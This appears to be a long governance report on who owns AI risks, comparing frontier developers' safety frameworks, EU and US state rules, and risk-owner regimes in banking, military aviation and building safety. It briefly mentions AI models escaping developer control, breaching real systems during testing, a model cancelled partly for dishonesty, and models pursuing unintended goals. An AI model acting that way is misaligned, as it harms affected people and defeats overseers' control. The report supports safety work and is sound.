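Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an "appropriate" governance body must find the safety case adequate before a model with dangerous capabilities becomes generally available. The framework names three councils that could make this decision, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Each dangerous capability level that the model has reached has its own safety case. Each case is therefore narrower than an argument that the whole system is safe, although the same council might read all the cases.

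At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to approve a release after receiving an assessment and a recommendation. At Meta, the research and product teams assess the residual risk, with other reviewers where necessary. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more information or requires more safeguards, so the decision is made by a group and the risk has no named owner.

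xAI's framework stated an intention to appoint risk owners, for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is closer to real ownership than a committee's approval. It would also leave open who owns a risk that involves two of these areas, such as a model that escapes its developer's control by breaking into other companies' computers.

### How twelve frameworks scored

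SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, compared 12 published frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. The four groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which concerns who does what and who checks it.

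Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%.

Independent checks were rare. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored more than 25%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues say that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

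Companies could improve their governance without new research, for example by appointing a risk owner or an auditor. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 companies on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance. Doing the same for risk analysis would score only 39%, perhaps because some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet.

These scores are based on companies' public documents, and a company may have risk owners it does not mention there or ignore the ones it names. The scoring involved judgement and measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The standard is also open to dispute, because it comes from an earlier proposal by SaferAI's own researchers and a company could reasonably manage its risks another way. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Its findings may still describe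 OpenAI's internal decisions fairly well, since the newer document relies on the older one for those.

### The EU's Commitment 8

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most company frameworks in describing who should own a risk. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code, published in July 2025, gives these companies a way to show they comply.

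Under Commitment 8 of the Code, companies are to define four responsibilities and assign them at suitable levels. A company that follows the arrangement below is presumed to have done this properly.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product |
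| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including carrying out assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Giving the board or a similar body evidence that the process is adequate | For example a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines model that banks use, with the board added. The executive who wants to release a model also owns the risk from it, and a colleague with no stake in the release checks the work. Owners can assign parts of their responsibility to managers below them, such as one for each product. Companies must also give everyone in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

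OpenAI's public framework covers the oversight in this arrangement but names no executives as owners. Anthropic's policy designates an officer who approves decisions and oversees how staff apply the policy. The Code would separate the officer's monitoring from the running of research and products, but Anthropic's policy does not bar the officer from doing both. These differences don't prove that either company is breaking the Code, because companies give the EU's AI Office more detail than they publish, and the Code lets them adapt the roles to their own structure. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

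The Code divides ownership by business activity instead of by type of risk. This helps when risks combine, since a head of product who owns an assistant's risks owns them whether they come from security flaws, manipulation or both. But it creates a new boundary between executives' responsibilities. Suppose a behavior that a model learns in training is harmless until the product team adds memory. The head of research and the head of product could each consider the result the other's problem. Only the chief executive or another shared superior could then settle who owns it.

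Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still meet the AI Act's requirements and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, require changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

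### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. That last duty is useful given the Hugging Face breach, which involved models OpenAI had not yet released.

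SB 53 specifies much less than the EU's Code about who should own a risk. A framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out, but the company may choose those practices. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can face a fine for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as breaking it. A company that names an owner and a deadline makes itself easier to hold to account than one that promises to act "as appropriate", because it is harder to show that a company broke a vague promise.

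The Act also protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. These measures make it safer to speak up, which, based on the volunteer's dilemma, may be more effective than adding reviewers. But the Act doesn't oblige anyone in particular to act on the reports.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably before it became final. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of its text with language close to California's. The final law takes effect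 in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should own a risk | Signatories assign four responsibilities | The company decides | Largely follows California |
| Deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, under the Code | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | 72 hours |
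| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might cost it far more. The American laws therefore depend heavily on outsiders reading what companies publish, and outsiders can judge a named owner's performance more easily than a general promise of good governance.

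### Harms below the threshold

The companies' frameworks and the state laws are meant to cover only some harms. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

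Suppose flattering advice from a chatbot contributes to 60 deaths in 60 unconnected conversations. The total is above 50, but the deaths didn't occur in a single incident, and flattery is not on the list. The council's wrong benefit claims and the bank's misleading credit memos are even further from the threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and might require a company to consider widespread damage to users' mental health. But the Code singles out only four risks for every signatory to address: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

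OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks only capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly and that the company could still reverse does not meet the last condition. Some filter is necessary, because a framework that tracked every possible harm would leave less time for the worst ones. But slower harms then need owners elsewhere in the company.

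Anthropic's policy also leaves important risks to other documents. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers or users, and the automation of research. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite dropped the policy's earlier references to cyber operations. Axios reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has found evidence that its models breached real systems during testing. The company has to consider cyberattacks under the EU's Code, so the risk may still have an owner, but the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties under the policy don't clearly include cyberattacks.

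Companies also manage ordinary product behaviour outside these frameworks. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of dishonesty, although honesty is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories. The framework does not set out who makes such decisions or who accepts the risk when the company decides to go ahead.

The frameworks are weakest on combinations of risks. A model might be fairly good at finding security flaws, fairly persuasive, and able to work alone for days, but below the highest level in each area. A criminal could have it befriend a company's employees over several weeks, talk one of them into revealing a password, and then search the network for weaknesses. Cybersecurity testers might measure only the last step. Under OpenAI's newer framework, monitoring after release would be the main protection against the manipulation, and the levels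 for most kinds of loss of control are still provisional. Every specialist could correctly report that the model had stayed below the threshold in their area.

OpenAI promises to weigh all the evidence when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but each threshold belongs to one category. Anthropic's overall assessment and the EU's Code are more demanding. The Code asks signatories to determine whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. It lets them choose the method, but they have few measurable limits to combine. In SaferAI's study, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

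## Does naming a single risk owner work?

Most frontier developers' frameworks do not name risk owners, and some researchers want them to. British and Australian banks, the British armed forces and the landlords of English tower blocks already follow versions of this approach, mostly because of earlier disasters. Their experience suggests that naming people makes senior managers more careful, but it does not yet suggest that fewer things go wrong.

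### What the proposals ask for

The fullest proposal comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that later scored the developers' frameworks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends that each risk have a senior manager who is personally responsible for it. The company would list these owners in a risk register open to every employee, along with the level of each risk before and after safeguards and a plan with deadlines and resources.

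The register would also pair key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model or its surroundings have become, with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. In a hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, the company must maintain a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If it can't reach that level, it must stop development until it can. An owner would therefore have specific measurements to watch after the release and a rule for when to act.

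Other people would check the owners. A chief risk officer would run the process and challenge the owners' decisions, but must not own any risks. A board committee would oversee senior management, and internal auditors would report to that committee so that the executives they audit could not silence them. Campos and colleagues also recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when there is less pressure from a release date.

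METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has drafted such duties in language that a company could copy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mostly follows the EU's Code of Practice, but is more specific. Under the draft, the head of research or product takes direct responsibility for the systemic risks from the company's models, and assigns managers further down tasks such as tracking one risk. The board's committee meets at least every three months and can take a concern to the full board without going through the chief executive. Auditors may interview researchers and attend their meetings.

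The draft also lists questions that people in these roles should be able to get answered. Are the company's unreleased models far more capable than the public knows? Would staff reliably notice if a model were pursuing goals nobody intended? How hard would it be for a few employees to steal a model or disable its safeguards? An owner who can't get these answers is in roughly the same position as the Nimrod project team, which was formally responsible for a risk it didn't understand.

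METR says that the draft does not represent its recommendations, and that it does not believe such a framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The draft shows how a company might word an owner's duties, but METR offers no evidence that naming a single owner works.

### One owner for what?

Campos and colleagues would assign each risk its own owner. METR's draft puts one executive in charge of all the risks from a company's models, which is closer to having one owner for each deployment. Some organisations rely on a chief risk officer instead. The earlier benefits assistant example shows how much this choice matters.

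| Arrangement | At the council | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner per risk | One manager owns privacy, another owns fraud and a third owns wrong payments | A known risk that nobody watches after approval | Combinations of risks, and risks that nobody has listed |
| One owner per deployment | The head of benefits owns whatever the assistant does | A risk that falls between two reviews of the same product | A fault that many products share |
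| One chief risk officer | An executive keeps the register and questions the owners | Listed risks without an owner, and totals that nobody has added up | Day-to-day decisions, which the officer does not make |

Giving each risk its own owner might not have prevented the council's problem. The assistant filed claims using outdated facts, and the privacy owner could have seen this as a payment problem while the payments owner saw it as a data problem. Covering such combinations would mean naming an owner for each pair of risks, which few companies would do, since a register of ten risks has 45 pairs.

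Campos and colleagues offer a partial solution, treating the total acceptable risk as a budget and dividing it among the model's capabilities. This would stop several small, known risks from adding up to a large one. But when an accident could involve two areas, somebody must decide which owner's budget the risk counts against, and each owner would prefer that it count against the other's.

The head of benefits, as owner of the whole deployment, could not pass the problem on in this way, because they would be responsible for wrong claims whatever the cause. But they would have to make decisions about security and machine learning with little knowledge of either. And if 20 products used the same faulty model, 20 owners might each see only a minor nuisance, so someone also has to look for problems across products.

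A sensible arrangement would therefore give each deployment one owner, who is responsible for any risk not assigned to somebody else. Specialists could manage particular risks for that owner, and a chief risk officer could look for patterns across products. Making the chief risk officer the only owner would be worse, because nobody independent would be left to challenge them.

### The Senior Managers regime

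Britain's rules for senior bankers are the closest large-scale test of personal ownership. The parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines model also found that bank executives had escaped accountability for the 2007–2009 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The rules, called the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, have applied to banks since March 2016.

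Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. Regulators also require banks to make a senior manager responsible for certain matters, such as the bank's approach to outsourcing and whistleblowing. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, requires banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity and business area. If something goes wrong, regulators ask whether the responsible manager took "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

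The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, published the main official assessment, *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, in 2020. It surveyed a sample of 140 firms, of which about 120 answered, as well as its own supervisors, and interviewed practitioners. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed industry behaviour for the better. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

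The survey's bias is a more serious problem than its size. A regulator was asking firms what they thought of its own rules, which the PRA itself gives as a reason for caution, and a larger survey would have the same bias. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the respondents made up less than 10% of about 1,500 firms, but a random sample of 120 would still put a figure of 95% within about 4 percentage points of the truth.

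A survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, which was not a regulator, found a smaller change. The share who believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Even this rise may have had other causes, because the mix of banks surveyed changed over those years and there was no comparison group without the regime.

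Interviews give a better idea of what managers do differently. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Several described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them, while others described managers who called in lawyers early and avoided risks to protect themselves. The change may also be concentrated among senior managers. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 of them and found less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. That would matter for AI releases, because the people who first notice a fault are often several levels below any risk owner.

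Australia introduced a similar regime for large banks in 2018. Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh studied it through 41 interviews at 15 banks. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports benefits including less groupthink in committees, since members knew that individuals would have to answer for the result. Executives consulted risk staff more often, and some approved spending on controls they might previously have refused. There was little sign that executives had retreated into their own areas, which is a danger when responsibility is divided among individuals. The most common complaint was the paperwork.

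Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) add a survey in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* and conclude that executives who felt more accountable worked more diligently. This plausibly explains how ownership helps. However, the rules came during a series of banking scandals and a public inquiry, which would have made executives nervous anyway.

Formal punishment has been rare. In the first four and a half years of the British regime, firms notified the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers 16 times, or about once a year for every 2,200 of the roughly 7,850 senior roles. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement was a failure. Their article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except as a signal.

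One case that did end in a fine resembles the problems with AI suppliers. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers had trouble using their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its IT supplier adequately. The supplier relied heavily on subcontractors, and TSB had not made sure that they were ready. Although much of the risk came from other companies, the regulator could identify someone at the bank whose job was to check. But the regime was already two years old when TSB moved the accounts, and having a responsible person did not prevent the failure.

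The British government now wants to halve the administrative burden of the regime while keeping its core. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that most respondents to a consultation supported more flexibility over the number of senior roles. Some warned that cutting too many roles would leave risks without clear owners or overload the people who remained.

All of this evidence concerns attitudes and reported behaviour. None of the studies compares the number of serious failures at banks with clear owners to the number at similar banks without them.

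### Chief risk officers in American banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured risk itself, although they studied the people who check risk owners rather than the owners. Their sample was 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from six facts about each bank. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

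Their main measure of danger was the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in one year had smaller losses of this kind the next year, after allowing for differences such as size. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer under the study's broad definition, so having one can't explain why some banks did better that year. The officer's power and the board's attention are more likely explanations. Another possibility is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this, since banks that had been badly exposed in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 still had weaker risk management in the following decade. Their further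 tests suggest that changes in a bank's appetite for risk don't explain the whole result, but they concede that cause and effect are very hard to separate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

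Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk in either comparison, and there was weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. A sample of 94 banks could miss a moderate effect, and the second comparison only covers banks near the thresholds. Even so, this study has the strongest design of any described here, and it gives companies little reason to expect that a new job title will make them safer.

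The two studies are compatible because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much power the officer had. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, in which banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis. An AI developer that appoints a chief risk officer who is modestly paid and reports to the head of product would resemble the banks that complied only on paper.

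### Duty holders in military aviation

The loss of Nimrod XV230 led to a stricter form of personal ownership. In April 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose rules make particular officers "duty holders" for the risk to life from flying. There are three levels of duty holder. The lowest is normally the commander of a base or force, the next is a more senior commander, and the highest is the head of the service. Each must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they can't, they pass it up to the next level, and if nobody can show that the risk is tolerable, routine flying should stop. A senior engineer and an experienced operator advise the duty holders.

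This arrangement addresses several of the Nimrod Review's criticisms. The person who commands the flying owns the risk, instead of a project team. Under the rule for passing risks upwards, an officer who lacks the power to fix a problem also can't just leave it on a list.

Commanders do sometimes halt flying. In April 2014 the RAF grounded the gliders it used to train air cadets because it could not be sure they were airworthy. Only part of the fleet returned to service, and that took years. The decision was disruptive, but grounding cadets' gliders is easier than grounding combat aircraft.

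An owner who can stop an activity may still be unable to make it safer. They can ground an aircraft with an order, but they need a budget, a supplier and several years to fit new equipment. Two Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth in July 2012, killing three people. The inquiry listed the lack of a collision warning system as one of the contributing factors, and the ministry had been considering such a system since the 1990s.

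It would be hard to prove from accident figures that duty holders save lives. Suppose a force averaged two fatal accidents a year before introducing duty holders, then had five in the next five years, half the expected ten. If the true rate had not changed, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer. The aircraft, the amount of flying and the wars would also have changed over those years. The case for duty holders therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind them and on decisions like the one about the gliders.

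### Accountable persons and building gateways

After the Grenfell Tower fire, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which creates both owners and gates. It applies in England to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. While people live in such a building, one or more "accountable persons" must assess and manage the risks of fire spreading and structural failure. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person, who must also produce a safety case report for the building. Having a principal helps where responsibility is divided, because two landlords can't each assume that the other has considered the whole building.

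But an accountable person is whoever owns or must repair the common parts, often a company or a council. The original bill would also have required a building safety manager for each building, but the government dropped the role because of its likely cost to residents. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report called for more personal commitments. It recommended that a senior manager at the main designer confirm that the company had taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe, and that a director or senior manager at the main contractor give a personal undertaking to take all reasonable care.

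The three gates, called gateways, come at the planning stage, before building work starts, and before residents move in. Since October 2023 the Building Safety Regulator has had to approve the design at the second gateway, using a team of people with different specialisms. The target for new buildings is 12 weeks, but in 2025 approvals commonly took around nine months, and delays continued into 2026. The regulator complained of poor applications, and builders complained of unclear guidance and too few qualified staff. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee criticised the delays, which also affected work to remove dangerous cladding. In January 2026 the government moved the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive to a separate body.

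These delays are a stronger argument against slow gates than against owners. A landlord could be fully accountable for dangerous cladding and have the money to replace it, but still wait months for somebody else's approval. The council faced the same problem when its repair needed two approvals. An AI company could avoid such delays by letting an owner switch off a feature or restore an earlier version without the approvals that a new release needs.

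The Act is too recent, and large fires too rare, to show whether accountable persons have made tall buildings safer.

### Objections to a single owner

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. A company could turn a risk owner into a moral crumple zone by giving a middle manager the title, ignoring their warnings and dismissing them after an accident.

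A company can give the title of risk owner to someone without real power, however the role is defined. Judging owners by whether they took reasonable steps, as British bank regulators do, protects them better than a definition can, because an owner who asked for a delay and was overruled can show what they did. This test probably causes some of the defensive record-keeping that Hickman and Brener's interviewees disliked. That seems acceptable if the records are short, since the test avoids punishing people for things they couldn't control. To judge whether owners have real power, outsiders could ask whether one has ever delayed a release and what happened to that person afterwards.

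Another objection is that nobody can understand every risk in a large AI system. This is true, but heads of hospitals and airlines also answer for work they could not do themselves. An owner needs enough knowledge to ask good questions, and advisers who will answer them honestly. Rydon's staff lacked that knowledge at Grenfell, whereas military duty holders have their own engineering adviser. The objection is stronger for new kinds of risk, because even specialists may not know what to ask about them.

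Naming one risk owner might also make other managers less careful about risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives soared after many of them appointed chief risk officers. According to a University of Toronto article, Pernell thinks other managers took the appointment as a sign that someone else was handling risk, so they had less reason to police their own behaviour. But many of the new officers also favoured derivatives as a way to raise profits for a given level of risk, which could explain the increase even if other managers were as careful as before. The Australian interviews suggest that managers don't become less careful, since executives there consulted risk staff more.

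Whether naming an owner helps overall depends on how alert the other reviewers already were. If each of the council's five reviewers had a 5% chance of noticing a fault outside their own area, together they would notice 23% of such faults. If naming an owner made all five stop looking, the owner would need to catch 23% to do as well. If each reviewer had a 20% chance instead, the owner would need to catch 67%. Naming an owner is therefore likely to help in an organisation where people keep to their own areas, but could do harm in one where they already watch for faults in each other's. In both, rewarding reviewers who report problems to the owner would reduce the danger that they stop looking.

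A single owner may also have a conflict of interest. In METR's draft the owner is the head of research or product, who may want to launch more than anyone else does. A head of safety would have less of a conflict, but would not control the schedule, the engineers or the design. Making that person the owner would also let the head of product treat safety as someone else's job. Campos and colleagues accept the conflict so that the owner has control, and rely on a separate chief risk officer, auditors and the board to contain it. The bank studies suggest that these checks do little unless the people who perform them have high standing. The studies don't show how well even a powerful risk officer could restrain a technology company racing its competitors.

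The most fundamental objection is that naming a single owner misrepresents how complex systems fail, and that only distributed accountability can work. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2016 that when many people's individually harmless actions combine to cause harm, everyone in the network should be responsible by default, whatever they intended, so that all of them have a reason to prevent it. For an AI product, the network can include a model developer, a supplier, a toolmaker and a customer, and an owner at one company can't give orders to the others.

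Floridi's proposal works for deciding who should answer for harm after it happens, but before then it recreates the bystanders' problem. Shared responsibility and a named owner can work together, and most of the British firms in the PRA's survey thought that individual responsibilities complemented the board's collective responsibility. The owner can be required to act first while everyone else keeps a duty to speak up.

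The supply chain is a harder problem. The bank with the lending assistant could name an owner who must get notice of changes, repeat the tests and stop using the product if the supplier won't cooperate. This is roughly what the regulator expected of TSB's chief information officer. But that owner can only protect the bank. If the fault is in a model that a thousand companies use, the model's developer needs to name an owner too, and the two owners need a way to contact each other.

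### What an owner needs

A risk owner can fix a problem only if they hear about it in time, have the authority to act on it, and have the money and staff to fix it. If an owner hears about 80% of serious problems in time, has the authority to act on 80% of those, and has the money and staff to fix 80% of the problems they can act on, they can fix only about 51% of all serious problems (0.8³).

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
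|---|---|---|
| One named person with written responsibilities | Surveys and interviews at British and Australian banks | Tested for reported behaviour, but not for failures |
| Independent checkers with high standing | Ellul and Yerramilli found lower risk where risk officers and boards were stronger; Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no benefit from creating the posts | Tested in banks, but cause and effect remain uncertain for standing |
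| Authority to stop a release | The RAF grounded its cadets' gliders | Used in practice, but its effect on accidents is untested |
| Budget and staff | The Tornados had no collision warning system | Argued from cases |
| Access to every review and to the underlying evidence | Nimrod's project team and TSB both relied on incomplete assurances | Argued from cases |
| Judgement by reasonable steps | British regulators apply this standard to senior bankers | Used in practice, but its effect is untested |
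| Ownership of combinations and unlisted risks by default | The reasoning about the council's assistant, and the banks' rule that every activity needs a responsible manager | Only argued |

The best-tested conditions are those researchers can most easily see from outside, such as who holds a post and how much it pays. How much information, money and authority an owner has may matter just as much, but companies rarely publish this.

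Of the conditions in the table, default ownership has the least evidence behind it, but it is the only one that deals directly with a risk nobody has thought of. The council could have established it with one sentence in its launch decision, making the head of benefits responsible for any harm from the assistant that no other manager had accepted. The head of benefits would then have had a reason to ask, before the launch, what the five reviewers had left out.

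## How can the whole system be reviewed as well as its parts?

A risk owner can look for what the reviewers left out with methods that engineers in aviation, medicine and other fields already use to examine whole systems. Some have begun to apply these methods to AI. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways a system could cause harm. Responsibility mapping links the work of preventing that harm to particular roles, and a safety case sets out the argument that the whole system is safe enough. The council could have used all three before it launched its benefits assistant, which filed claims using outdated household facts.

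### Working backwards from the losses

STPA applies Nancy Leveson's control theory of accidents before anything has gone wrong. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the conditions that could lead to them (hazards), and a constraint that would rule out each hazard.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back to each controller.
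3. For every control action, meaning an order or decision that changes something, they ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

One loss at the council would be a family falling into debt because of a wrong claim. The hazard is that the council pays on a claim that doesn't match the household's circumstances, and the constraint is that the assistant must not file outdated facts. In the diagram, the resident instructs the assistant, the assistant files claims with the benefits office, and the office pays. Step three is to ask four standard questions about each action.

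| Question about filing a claim | Unsafe case at the council |
|---|---|
| What if the assistant doesn't do it? | It misses a renewal deadline and the payments stop |
| What if it does it wrongly? | It files facts that have changed |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | It files before asking whether anything has changed |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | It keeps renewing a claim after the family has left the city |

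An analyst could write the second row without knowing about any flaw in the memory. Step four leads the analyst to the flaw through the ways control can fail: a controller may decide badly, it may have wrong or missing information, its order may not arrive, or the order may have the wrong effect. The assistant knows only what it remembers about a household, and nothing corrects that memory when a partner moves in.

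Google engineers describe a similar failure in an article for USENIX, a computing association. In 2021 a program that set limits on computing capacity received far too low a figure for one important service and calculated a limit below what the service needed. The system held the change back for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The change then took effect and caused a significant outage. The engineers have found that people often understand the feedback a controller receives less well than the orders it sends.

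Some of the constraints can become rules that software enforces. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give another example of an interaction risk. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a meeting, and an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts reveals the reason when it emails a colleague to move the meeting. They propose a separate program that would forbid some sequences of actions, require others, and ask the user about doubtful ones. They built a mathematical model of such a system, and an automatic search of it found leaks only when the rules were absent. The search covered only sequences up to a fixed length, and they had not yet built the program for a real product.

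The council could require the filing software to reject any claim unless the resident has confirmed the household details in the same conversation. This works whatever the language model writes, but it guarantees only that the resident pressed a button. Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention when software asks for confirmation too often, so the council should ask only about facts that affect the payment.

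### Mapping who does what

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to map responsibility for AI systems that could hurt people. The map contains actors (people, organisations and AI systems), the things they decide, do or fail to do, and resources such as data and warnings. Lines show which actor has each task, which actors use the result and which are subordinate to others. A team then uses a list of prompts to check whether each task is missing, late or badly done, whether two actors have it, and whether it belongs to the wrong actor or to one that already has too much to do.

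They tried this on their own AI system for predicting complications of diabetes, and found that they still needed to assign someone to check the software tools behind it. The map also showed that the remedies for several faults depended on the same doctor, who would have to question the patient, study the system's explanations and use clinical judgement, all in one consultation. Separate reviewers could each accept "the doctor will check" as a safeguard without noticing how much work they had together given the doctor. So far, support for the method comes from such examples and expert review, and nobody has shown that it prevents accidents.

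On the council's map, the household record is a resource. The resident supplies the facts, the assistant stores them and uses them to file claims, and the privacy team checks that residents can correct them. No one is assigned to check that the facts are still true. Residents are expected to catch errors, but they can't do this because they never see the claim. The council can now make the head of benefits the owner of this risk, with the power to switch off filing. The product manager must keep a confirmation screen in place, and the head of testing must test the memory and the filing together.

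### A matrix with an empty row

With the hazards from STPA and the reviews from its launch file, the council can draw up a matrix.

| Hazard | Privacy | Security | Legal | Model testing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else reads a resident's record | Access rules | Login test | – | – | – |
| The assistant misstates the benefit rules | – | – | – | Test questions | – |
| Residents trust the advice too much | – | – | Warning notice | – | – |
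| Residents find the assistant too hard to use | – | – | – | – | User trial |
| **The assistant files outdated facts (EMPTY ROW)** | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** |

The rows have to come from an analysis of harm. If the council had copied them from the five teams' checklists, every row would have had an entry. Each cell should also name the evidence. Otherwise, the privacy team might have ticked the last row because residents can correct their records.

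Another table is useful for what each team expects of the others.

| Gate | Assumption | Who must make it true | At launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Residents will notice outdated facts and correct them | Product | False: nothing prompts them to look |
| Security | A logged-in resident has agreed to what the assistant files | Product | False: residents agree to a renewal without seeing the details |
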